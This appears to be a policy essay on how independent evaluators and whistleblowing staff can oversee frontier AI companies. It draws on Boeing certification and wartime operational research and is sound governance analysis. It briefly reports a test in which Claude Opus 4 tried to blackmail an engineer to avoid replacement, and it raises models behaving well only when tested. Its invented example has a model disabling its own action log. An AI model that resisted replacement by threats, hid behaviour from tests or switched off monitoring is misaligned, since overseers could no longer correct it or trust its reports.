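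The assessors' contact with staff is more restricted. Apollo can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in the article that no assessor could read the company's internal messages, where employees tell one another what worries them. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

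Even a frank conversation may not get into a report. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Checking has some value, since a remark may be gossip or a misunderstanding. But an employee who knows the company will have to confirm a remark also knows the company will hear about it. Relations were already tense. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them blamed their contacts with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

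Transluce, an outsider on a six-week visit to OpenAI, has better protection in its written terms. It takes no payment from OpenAI, and it can bring a dispute over access directly to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that oversees release decisions. The committee will also receive the full report without redactions. But OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff before they start, and it can refuse requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

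The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, was harsher. Mowshowitz seems right, because Transluce itself rejects the comparison with an employee and OpenAI has published nothing describing access that matches what METR received at Anthropic. Google signed the same White House accord on outside evaluation as OpenAI and Anthropic, but no comparable arrangement at Google DeepMind seems to be public.

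*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, which can help in judging how much confidence such visits should give. It places the best existing practice at the first level, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company, which the paper describes as impossible with present methods. METR's position at Anthropic looks closer to the second level than to the first. The OpenAI pilots, each confined to a few models or a single training run, are harder to place that high. Several contributors to the proposal worked for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain work from it.

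### What the companies must do by law

Anthropic and OpenAI set up these arrangements voluntarily. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Under the accord, which has no legal force, companies should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which leaves them to choose the auditor and decide what to show it.

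Existing law focuses on the frameworks. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own rules. Stelling and colleagues note that it's still unclear what would count as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since it's hard to prove that a company broke a commitment that says only that it "may consider pausing". In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't define the term.

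When Amodei announced his company's delay in November, he also called for a law that would require risk assessments before training, independent testing, and embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Under the law, regulators could block a commercial release, or even training and internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable. The chief executive would then no longer have the final say in the most dangerous cases. The evaluators now at Anthropic and OpenAI can publish criticism and complain about missing records, but they cannot stop a release.

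## What protects AI company staff who report bad news?

METR can dispute Anthropic's redactions in public partly because its staff do not work for Anthropic. A safety researcher employed by Anthropic has to rely on the company's reporting policy, the contract they signed, and any legal protections.

### Reporting a concern inside the company

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded twelve safety frameworks and scored what each company promised staff who speak up. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90 percent, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75 percent. OpenAI scored 25 percent because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy without committing the company to protect people from retaliation.

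That score was for the framework, not the policy. In its survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI said its policy already set out penalties for retaliation. Under the current version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff can phone or write to an Integrity Line without giving their names, and OpenAI says it has no access to the data that would identify them. The company also promises protection from retaliation, which includes demotion, reduced responsibilities and deliberate isolation. An employee needs only a reasonable belief that a safety concern deserves more attention.

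OpenAI promises less about what happens after a report. Its Compliance team, which runs the line, reviews a safety concern with experts and decides whether to send it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance may instead take no further action if it concludes that the right people are already dealing with the matter. OpenAI says the review is not a formal investigation. So a researcher who thinks the right people made the wrong decision could follow the whole procedure without the board hearing of it.

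OpenAI sets time targets for handling reports of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, but not for safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticized the earlier policy for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Putting Compliance in charge helps only if that team is independent of the lawyers, and OpenAI does not state in the policy whom Compliance answers to.

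Anonymity also protects staff less in a small team. If eight people saw a test result and two of them objected to it in a meeting, a manager who reads an anonymous complaint about the result will suspect those two.

Anthropic kept its whistleblowing policy private until December 2025, when it published rules for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a campaign group, called this partial in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). In February 2026, Anthropic added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, staff can also use an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety concerns, but the anonymous channel is specifically for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Also in February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge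 to pause, so an employee who objects to continuing without adequate safeguards may have no breach to report.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that their policies covered credible safety concerns even when nobody had broken a rule. xAI's policy covered only violations of the law, although Stelling and colleagues had given the company's framework a score of 75 percent. None of the four said its policy set out specific remedies for retaliation, such as compensation or reinstatement.

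AIWI warns that internal policies in the United States usually create no legally enforceable rights. Most technology workers there are employed at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI also cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation.

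The figure does not show which route is safer unless we also know how many people used each. Suppose 950 whistleblowers report internally and 50 go outside, and 100 people suffer retaliation, 90 of whom reported internally. The retaliation rate is then about 9.5 percent for internal reporters and 20 percent for those who went outside.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The money was vested equity, a stake in the company that he had already earned. After news coverage, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their equity, removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released most of the people who had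 signed it.

A confidentiality clause can stop a former researcher from publishing secret test results. A non-disparagement clause can also stop him from calling the company careless, even if he relies only on public facts. Security may justify keeping the test results secret, but it doesn't justify forbidding criticism that reveals no secrets.

That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, about OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they alleged that the agreements could have penalised workers for raising concerns with federal regulators, and that workers had to give up their right to the compensation federal law offers whistleblowers.

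In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they feared were still legal. TechRepublic lists their four demands:

1. Companies should not enforce agreements that forbid disparagement.
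2. They should create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company, regulators or independent organisations.
3. They should support open criticism, with allowances for trade secrets.
4. They should not retaliate against whistleblowers.

Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* adds that the protection was to cover people who went public.

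The companies have met some of these demands. OpenAI introduced its Integrity Line in April 2024, shortly before the letter, and now tells staff that they may go to outside authorities without informing the company. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues graded, Anthropic promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Of three companies that described the clauses in their agreements to the Future of Life Institute, one said it had no restrictions that could deter safety disclosures, and the other two said theirs limited only public disclosure.

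Protection for going public remains the hardest to secure. The institute asked whether companies protected staff who went to outsiders, such as regulators or journalists, after internal channels had failed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose "full". But OpenAI added a note that its policy specifically protected reports to government agencies. Its current policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct, so an OpenAI employee who relied on the survey answer and called a newspaper could lose their job.

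### What researchers may publish

Staff can also publish bad news as ordinary research, if the company lets them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and now delayed papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategic. Researchers also told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release work that made Gemini look worse than its rivals. That December, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more hesitant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left after complaining that his team was being pulled towards advocacy. OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research.

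Both reports relied heavily on unnamed current and former staff, who may have had grievances. Outsiders could hardly check these accounts without seeing the unpublished papers.

Companies sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it disclosed in the accompanying report that, in a fictional test scenario, the model often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. Anthropic's voluntary risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 is another example. These cases show that commercial interests do not always prevent disclosure, though a company that markets itself as careful also gains something from being frank.

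Companies' written commitments gave outside researchers little more protection than they gave staff. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies zero on committing to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. Brundage and colleagues point out that readers of public information seldom know whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

Brundage and colleagues also accept that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential. The risk of helping criminals or competitors is a good reason to restrict who reads a finding, but not to keep it from the board or from a regulator that can protect secrets.

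Companies also want staff to argue frankly, just as Larnder wanted scientists to when he let them criticise Coastal Command in drafts that only the command would read. OpenAI tells employees that safety concerns often need a lot of context and are best discussed in the course of normal work. Researchers will write down fewer half-formed doubts if they expect every one to reach a newspaper, but also if they expect a frank memo to damage their careers. A company that wants candour therefore has to protect the people who write such memos as well as keep the memos confidential.

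### What the law adds

In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) advised the state that whistleblower protections were a key way to learn what AI companies were doing. That September, California passed SB 53, which includes such protections. The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's existing general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers, though the AI Whistleblower Protection Act is the main bill proposing one.

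| | California's SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and others | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act and of other listed EU laws | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law on AI, or failure to respond to a specific danger |
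| To whom | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over them or power to investigate | The company, national or EU authorities, and in limited cases the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a supervisor |
| Remedy | Court orders and legal fees | Interim relief and compensation under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
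| In force | 1 January 2026 | Member states had to apply the directive from December 2021; it covers AI Act breaches from August 2026 | Not yet law |

SB 53 covers most of the safety researchers discussed here, but not contractors, or engineers in other roles who find a problem. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees SB 53 doesn't cover if they report a suspected crime or breach of regulations.

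The law also sets a high threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The testers who had doubts about GPT-4o would have struggled to meet that threshold. They could have claimed protection more easily if OpenAI had broken its own framework, because that would also breach SB 53.

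For the dangers it covers, SB 53 goes further than OpenAI's policy. A large developer must give staff an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A serious enough warning should therefore reach the board even if Compliance thinks the right people are already dealing with it.

SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

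According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. SB 53 had just taken effect, but it might not have helped her, since harm to children who use a chatbot does not obviously fit the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

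The European directive covers far more people, and it is the only one of the three that expressly protects some disclosures to the public. OpenAI summarises the conditions in an appendix for its European staff. Employees may go public if they have reported the matter and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. They may also go public if they reasonably believe reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. It is less clear how far the directive protects someone who works in San Francisco on a model that the company also sells in Europe.

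Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill on 15 May 2025. It would come closest to the Right to Warn letter, because a company's failure to respond to a specific danger could count as a violation even if no other law forbade what the company was doing. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before new members take their seats in January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

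Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* reports that the Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026, would protect whistleblowers but override state rules on AI development for three years. The override might include parts of SB 53, so whether California's researchers would gain or lose protection would depend on the final wording. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what the party will do about AI and that the states may move faster.

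Older laws help in some cases. Federal securities law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so its staff may be able to use that law if the company misleads investors about safety. In *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the law firm Debevoise warned employers that an internal complaint about AI can raise questions of disclosure, internal controls and criminal liability. Federal prosecutors now ask whether a company has assessed the risks of the AI it uses, so a company that ignores a researcher's memo may later have to explain the memo to them.

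### Do people speak?

There is little good survey evidence. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. But it campaigns for better policies, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to AIWI. A useful survey would ask a random sample of safety staff whether they had held back a concern in the past year, and why.

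Counts of people who did speak are easier to find. Besides six whistleblowers who eventually gave their names, AIWI identified sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists. In one, some Anthropic engineers worried about a Pentagon request to remove restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from a $200 million contract. These cases show that some people will take the risk. They also suggest that some insiders trust reporters more than official channels, although others may have gone to the press because an internal report had failed. The count cannot include people who stayed silent, or those whose managers listened and fixed the problem.

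Open letters give staff some protection when many people sign them. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that more than 600 Google employees signed a letter in the spring of 2026 urging their chief executive to reject classified military work. Google agreed to the work anyway. A company would find it hard to dismiss 600 people for one letter, but a researcher who knows about a particular failed test may have only a few colleagues who could sign with him.

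Others resign so that they can speak. Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's priorities when he left. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his equity had vested and warned that AI could kill all humans, as NDTV reported. Unlike Kokotajlo, Coxon gave up equity he had not yet earned, so he lost it without any threat under an exit agreement. An employee in his position loses money by leaving early even if the company does nothing wrong. He also loses access to the company's records, so he can warn about the models he worked on but not about the next one.

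## Which of Blackett's terms would protect access and candour in an AI company?

Better working terms might let a researcher like Jacob Coxon speak out without resigning. Blackett and his colleagues developed their terms in military headquarters, which had no products to sell, so a fair test of those terms also needs an example from a business.

### The employees who certified Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, authorises some Boeing employees to approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays the roughly 1,000 people who do this work. They resemble safety researchers at AI companies, but they also have the power to refuse approval.

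One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote.

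It describes a survey that Boeing ran in November 2016, at the height of the aircraft's certification. More than 520 members of the certification unit took part. Of the certifiers who responded, 39 percent thought they had experienced undue pressure, and 80 percent of those, or about 31 percent of all respondents, had experienced it more than once. Their comments mentioned workload, schedules and the confusion of working for the FAA and Boeing at once.

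When the committee asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the 39 percent, he stressed that 97 percent of employees in the survey understood the process for reporting undue pressure. The two figures can both be right, because employees can know how to report pressure and still feel it.

Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* (2022) gives figures from two later surveys.

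| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 60 percent | 71 percent |
| Had encountered interference | 40.1 percent | 13.9 percent |
| Worried about retaliation for reporting it | 37.1 percent | 24.1 percent |

The comparison is rough because Boeing ran the first survey itself, while an outside firm ran the second with questions it had developed with the FAA. At face value, interference fell by 65 percent and fear of retaliation by only 35 percent. The smaller drop in fear is plausible, since people remember what happened to a colleague long after the managers have changed.

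Boeing had also reorganised the unit. An expert panel ordered by Congress finished reviewing the company in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, found fewer opportunities for retaliation than before, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking that sets the order of layoffs. Some engineers hardly dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones.

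The pressure also continued. The FAA (2025) proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it found that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a certifier to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, even though the certifier had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards.

### Unfiltered records and a place in the unit

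Blackett's term on unfiltered records mainly protects access. E. J. Williams found the fault in Coastal Command's depth-charge settings because he could read the individual attack reports as well as the average taken from them. In an AI company, the equivalent would be standing permission to open training transcripts, test results, usage logs and saved copies of a model. Standing permission also helps candour a little, because a researcher who must request each file reveals his suspicion to the team he suspects.

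Researchers can be misled even when they have all the files. Bomber Command's scientists had the sortie reports, but crews shot down by upward-firing guns filed none. An AI company's records have a similar gap if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Such gaps call for better records and don't justify restricting access to the existing ones. Security is a reason to restrict access to a model's weights, but somebody outside the product teams should then decide which researchers may work with them.

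Blackett's second term, a place inside the operating unit, gives scientists access to information that nobody has written down. Fighter Command's section declined after it moved to Garston, though it presumably kept its right to see the files. Under this term, safety researchers in an AI company would sit near the teams that train models and attend launch planning meetings.

Closeness can weaken candour, though. According to the preface to the RAF's official history, *Operational Research in the Royal Air Force*, many results came from teamwork between scientists and staff officers. Such teamwork is a good way to improve a search pattern, but it makes impartial judgement of the pattern harder. Similarly, a researcher who helped design a safeguard will find it hard to report that it is useless.

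Boeing's experience suggests that strict separation also has drawbacks. The FAA panel heard from employees who hesitated to discuss compliance with one another, and some said a heated discussion could look like interference. Certifiers at sites far from the main factories also felt less supported. An AI company could instead let all its safety researchers attend the same meetings, but have some build safeguards and others only test them.

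### Whom researchers answer to, and who pays them

The RAF wanted its analysts to report to the officer who used the equipment, not to the ministry that made it. This term mainly protects candour, and it changes most when applied to a company, because the chief executive both decides on releases and heads the organisation that builds the model. A researcher who reports to the chief executive is better protected than one who reports to the head of product, but still works for the manufacturer. A safety committee of the board comes closest to being a decision-maker that does not build the model.

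Dickins could see Harris whenever he wanted, but according to Dyson, Dickins never pressed the proposal to remove the gun turrets. So more than one person needs to be allowed to use a direct line. The line also needs to be followed in practice, not just drawn on the organisation chart. According to American Machinist, the FAA alleged that staff in two of Boeing's certification units reported to managers outside the approved structure from November 2017 to July 2019. The FAA announced that Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle that case and another about undue pressure.

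A witness quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee had an even closer conflict of interest. He was responsible both for testing engines for the FAA and for preparing General Electric's engines to pass the same tests. A safety researcher would be in the same position if they trained a model to refuse dangerous requests and then ran the test that decided whether it refused often enough.

A separate employer protects candour more strongly, because a manager cannot cut the pay of someone he does not employ. Larry Cohan, whose employer was outside the US Navy, could refuse to invent a number for an angry admiral. But outside employers have interests too. In July 1943 the chief of the division that had arranged the American analysts' contract signed the order restricting what they could circulate. Outsiders also usually see less than staff, as the assessors at OpenAI have found.

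Boeing's certifiers had a special status but still worked for Boeing, so managers could influence them through pay. The supervisors who controlled an engineer's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of his work for the FAA. An AI company that wants to protect its researchers would therefore have to let someone outside the product teams decide their pay, promotion and redundancy. For outside auditors, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. The waiting period matters because an evaluator who hopes to join a company next year has some of the same reasons to please it as an employee does.

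### Choosing problems and keeping quiet outside

Freedom to choose problems protects both access and candour. It let two army analysts criticise the bombing of Caen without being asked. Where analysts may see only the records for an assigned problem, as under Morse and Kimball's rule, this freedom also affects which records they can see.

AI companies particularly need this freedom. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks focus on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A researcher who tests only for those categories will find other risks by accident, if at all.

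Ackoff complained that analysts picked problems to suit their favourite techniques, which is a reason not to let researchers choose all their own questions. A company could sensibly reserve part of each researcher's time, and some computing power, for questions the researchers choose themselves. The amount of computing power has to be fixed and measurable, because OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never received the share it was promised.

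Larnder's bargain protected candour only inside the command, where scientists could be frank if they kept its failures from outsiders. It worked well for Coastal Command's study of aiming errors, but less well for outsiders who needed the part of a report that Larnder would have removed.

The bargain also assumes that someone inside keeps track of the concerns people raise frankly. Boeing's employees distrusted the anonymity of the company's reporting system and preferred to tell their managers, but the panel could not verify that anyone recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. Employees may therefore warn their managers frankly without the company having any record of it.

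In wartime the War Cabinet stood above every command and could demand the facts. If an AI company stays silent, a finding may never reach any authority able to act on it. Confidentiality rules should therefore allow safety researchers to report findings to the board and regulators. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits, with the full report going to directors, executives and in some cases regulators, while the public may get a redacted version. They would let the company correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions.

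### Should safety researchers have a veto?

The hardest of Blackett's terms to apply in an AI company is that analysts advise but do not decide. One argument for keeping it is that a product team has less reason to hide an embarrassing transcript from researchers who cannot cancel the launch. If researchers could cancel launches, executives would also have a reason to appoint people unlikely to object, and a researcher who had approved a model would find it harder to report later that it was dangerous.

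The experience of Boeing's certifiers supports part of this argument. They could withhold approval, but colleagues who needed it pressed them to give it, and the power to refuse did not give them the independence to do so. FAA staff also told the panel of cases in which the agency's managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled the certifiers without consulting them.

However, when a warning is only advice, a leader under commercial pressure can ignore it without immediate consequences. In June 2018 Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the 737 MAX, warned the general manager of the 737 program that exhausted employees were bypassing established procedures. He recommended a temporary halt to production. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, he waited more than five weeks for a meeting, and Boeing continued to increase production.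 The committee found no evidence that the faults he described contributed to either 737 MAX crash, so his case doesn't prove that a halt would have saved anyone.

The case of the certifier whom a colleague pressed to approve a non-compliant aircraft can also support the veto, since nobody would have pressed him if his signature had not mattered. The pressure also broke a rule, so the regulator could propose a fine, whereas an executive who overrules a safety researcher at an AI company may not break any rule.

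There are courses between the two positions:

1. **A written answer.** The FAA panel recommended that Boeing formally acknowledge every flight-safety concern its pilots and test crews raise. A manager at the appropriate level would reply in good time, and the FAA could ask to see the whole exchange. At an AI company, the chief executive would have to answer a safety objection before the release. He could still say no, but he would have to put his name to the reason.
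2. **An appeal to the board.** Researchers who think the answer is wrong could take it to the directors. Pierson tried this in February 2019. He wrote to every Boeing director and got no reply, and the second crash came less than three weeks later. A right of appeal therefore needs a deadline by which the directors must answer.
3. **A short hold.** Researchers could postpone a release for a few days, perhaps twice a year, after which it would go ahead unless the board extended the delay. Product teams would have less to fear from this than from a veto, though they might still press researchers not to use it.

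A written answer, a hold and board review work best together, because the answer gives the board something to review and the hold gives it time. A regulator is better placed to have a permanent veto, because its income does not depend on the launch. Until a law creates such a regulator, the board has to do that job, but it is weaker in that role because its directors also answer to shareholders.

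| Term | What it mainly protects | Case for | Case against | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered records | Access | Williams's depth-charge study | Lost bombers left no reports | Standing permission to open transcripts, logs and saved models |
| A place in the operating unit | Access, at some risk to candour | Fighter Command's move to Garston | Coastal Command's stake in the Biscay patrols | A desk near the training teams and a seat at launch meetings |
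| Answering to the decision-maker, not the builder | Candour | The RAF's refusal to let the ministry control its analysts | Dickins and the gun turrets | A line to the chief executive and another to the board |
| Freedom to choose problems | Both | The Caen report | Ackoff's complaint about favourite techniques | Reserved time and computing power |
| Advice without decision | Access | Commanders' support for their sections | Resistance to the 1943 paper on Liberators | Written answers, appeals and short holds |
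| Frankness for outside silence | Candour inside only | The study of aiming errors | Larnder's rule on rewriting reports | Confidential drafts, with full findings for the board and regulators |
| A separate employer or status | Candour, often with less access | Cohan's refusal to invent a number | The US Navy order of July 1943 | Outside evaluators, and staff pay set outside the product teams |

### Where the comparison fails

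A wartime commander and his analysts wanted to beat the same enemy. Harris may not have liked hearing that his crews missed Essen, but he lost aircraft by not knowing it. A company, however, can sometimes profit from ignorance, at least for a while. If a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the company may have to buy safeguards or delay a launch, and the memo reporting the result may later turn up in a lawsuit. Pierson recalled telling the 737 program's general manager that the military would stop an operation with such warning signs, and the manager replying that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

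The contrast between military commands and companies is easy to exaggerate. Commanders also defended their reputations and their share of the aircraft, and companies also suffer from disasters. By December 2019 Boeing had about 400 undelivered 737 MAX aircraft in storage and was about to suspend production. But that loss came long after the savings from keeping to schedule, and the executives who gain from a launch may have left before the damage appears.

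The harm may also fall on people who have no say in the decision. Passengers had no part in Boeing's production meetings, and most people whom a dangerous AI model could hurt will never have been its customers. Wartime practice offers little help here, because Bomber Command usually measured efficiency by bombs on the target and aircraft lost, a measure that included the civilians being bombed only as part of the target. Analysts who serve a decision-maker's aims will overlook the same harms he does. An AI company would have to tell its researchers explicitly to count harm to outsiders, and give somebody outside the company a way to check that they do.

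Blackett's method also depended on repetition. Coastal Command attacked U-boats hundreds of times, so Williams could study what usually happened. Nobody can study AI catastrophes that way. If a company released 50 models, each with the same independent risk p of disaster, the chance of having no disasters would be (1 − p)⁵⁰. That equals 5 percent when p is about 0.058, so a record of 50 releases without a disaster can't comfortably rule out a risk of one in 20 per release.

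With evidence this thin, most serious warnings will be uncertain, so Blackett's preference for silence over "academic doubt" could do real damage. In June 2016 Boeing engineers had no proof of a problem, but they were right to ask whether pilots would have trouble if MCAS activated repeatedly. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, colleagues largely dismissed such concerns or did not address them adequately.

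### A doubtful warning a week before launch

This example and its figures are invented. A company plans to release a model on a Monday. A week earlier, a safety researcher finds that the model switched off the record of its own actions in three of 400 test runs. A known software fault would cause this about once in 400 runs, while a real tendency to avoid monitoring would cause it about four times.

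Under the Poisson distribution, which Blackett also used, the chance of exactly three cases is 0.061 if the fault is the only cause and 0.195 if the tendency is real, or about 3.2 times as high. Before the test, she gave the tendency a 7 percent chance of being real, and now she gives it about 19 percent.

Another 2,000 runs would take four days and cost $1 million. They should produce about five cases if the fault is the only cause and about 20 if the tendency is real. If the company treats 11 or more cases as a danger sign, it will reach the wrong conclusion about 1 percent of the time, whichever explanation is true.

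Suppose that releasing a model with the tendency would cause $200 million of damage, of which the company would pay $30 million. Postponing the launch, whether to test the model or to repair it, costs the company $20 million each time. Ignoring the small chance of a misleading test, the expected losses are:

| Choice | Loss to the company | Loss to everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Release without the test | 0.2 × 30 = $6 million | 0.2 × 200 = $40 million |
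| Test before the planned launch | 1 + 0.2 × 20 = $5 million | $5 million |
| Postpone the launch in order to test | 1 + 20 + 0.2 × 20 = $25 million | $25 million |

So if the chief executive hears by Tuesday, he should order the test even if he cares only about the company's money. If he doesn't hear until Friday, testing would cause a delay that costs the company more than it expects to lose by skipping the test, so the company's interest would conflict with the public's.

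**She reports to the head of product.** He agrees that the result is odd and asks for stronger evidence, which she can't produce because the launch team is using all the spare computing power. He hasn't suppressed anything, and he may sincerely believe that the software fault explains the result. The model goes out on Monday without the chief executive learning that there was a question.

**She reports to a head of safety who advises the chief executive.** The outcome now depends on him. If he passes on the doubt on Tuesday, the chief executive will probably order the test. But the head of safety may apply Blackett's rule and decide that a one in five chance is too weak to raise with a busy chief executive. If he waits until Friday to be more certain, the chief executive can reject a delay for sound commercial reasons, and nobody else will know.

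**She has a right to a written answer, an appeal and a short hold on the launch.** On Monday evening she sends the chief executive and the head of safety a one-page note giving the probability, the proposed test and its cost. The chief executive has a day to reply. He orders the test, because otherwise he would have to explain in writing why he would not spend the $1 million. If the note reached him late and he refused the test, she could hold the launch while the board's safety committee read her note and his answer.

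The directors might still side with him. They could decide that $25 million is too much to spend on a one in five chance, particularly if nobody has told them to count the $170 million loss that other people would bear. Even the third arrangement only requires the directors to decide whether to impose that loss, and can't make them care about it.
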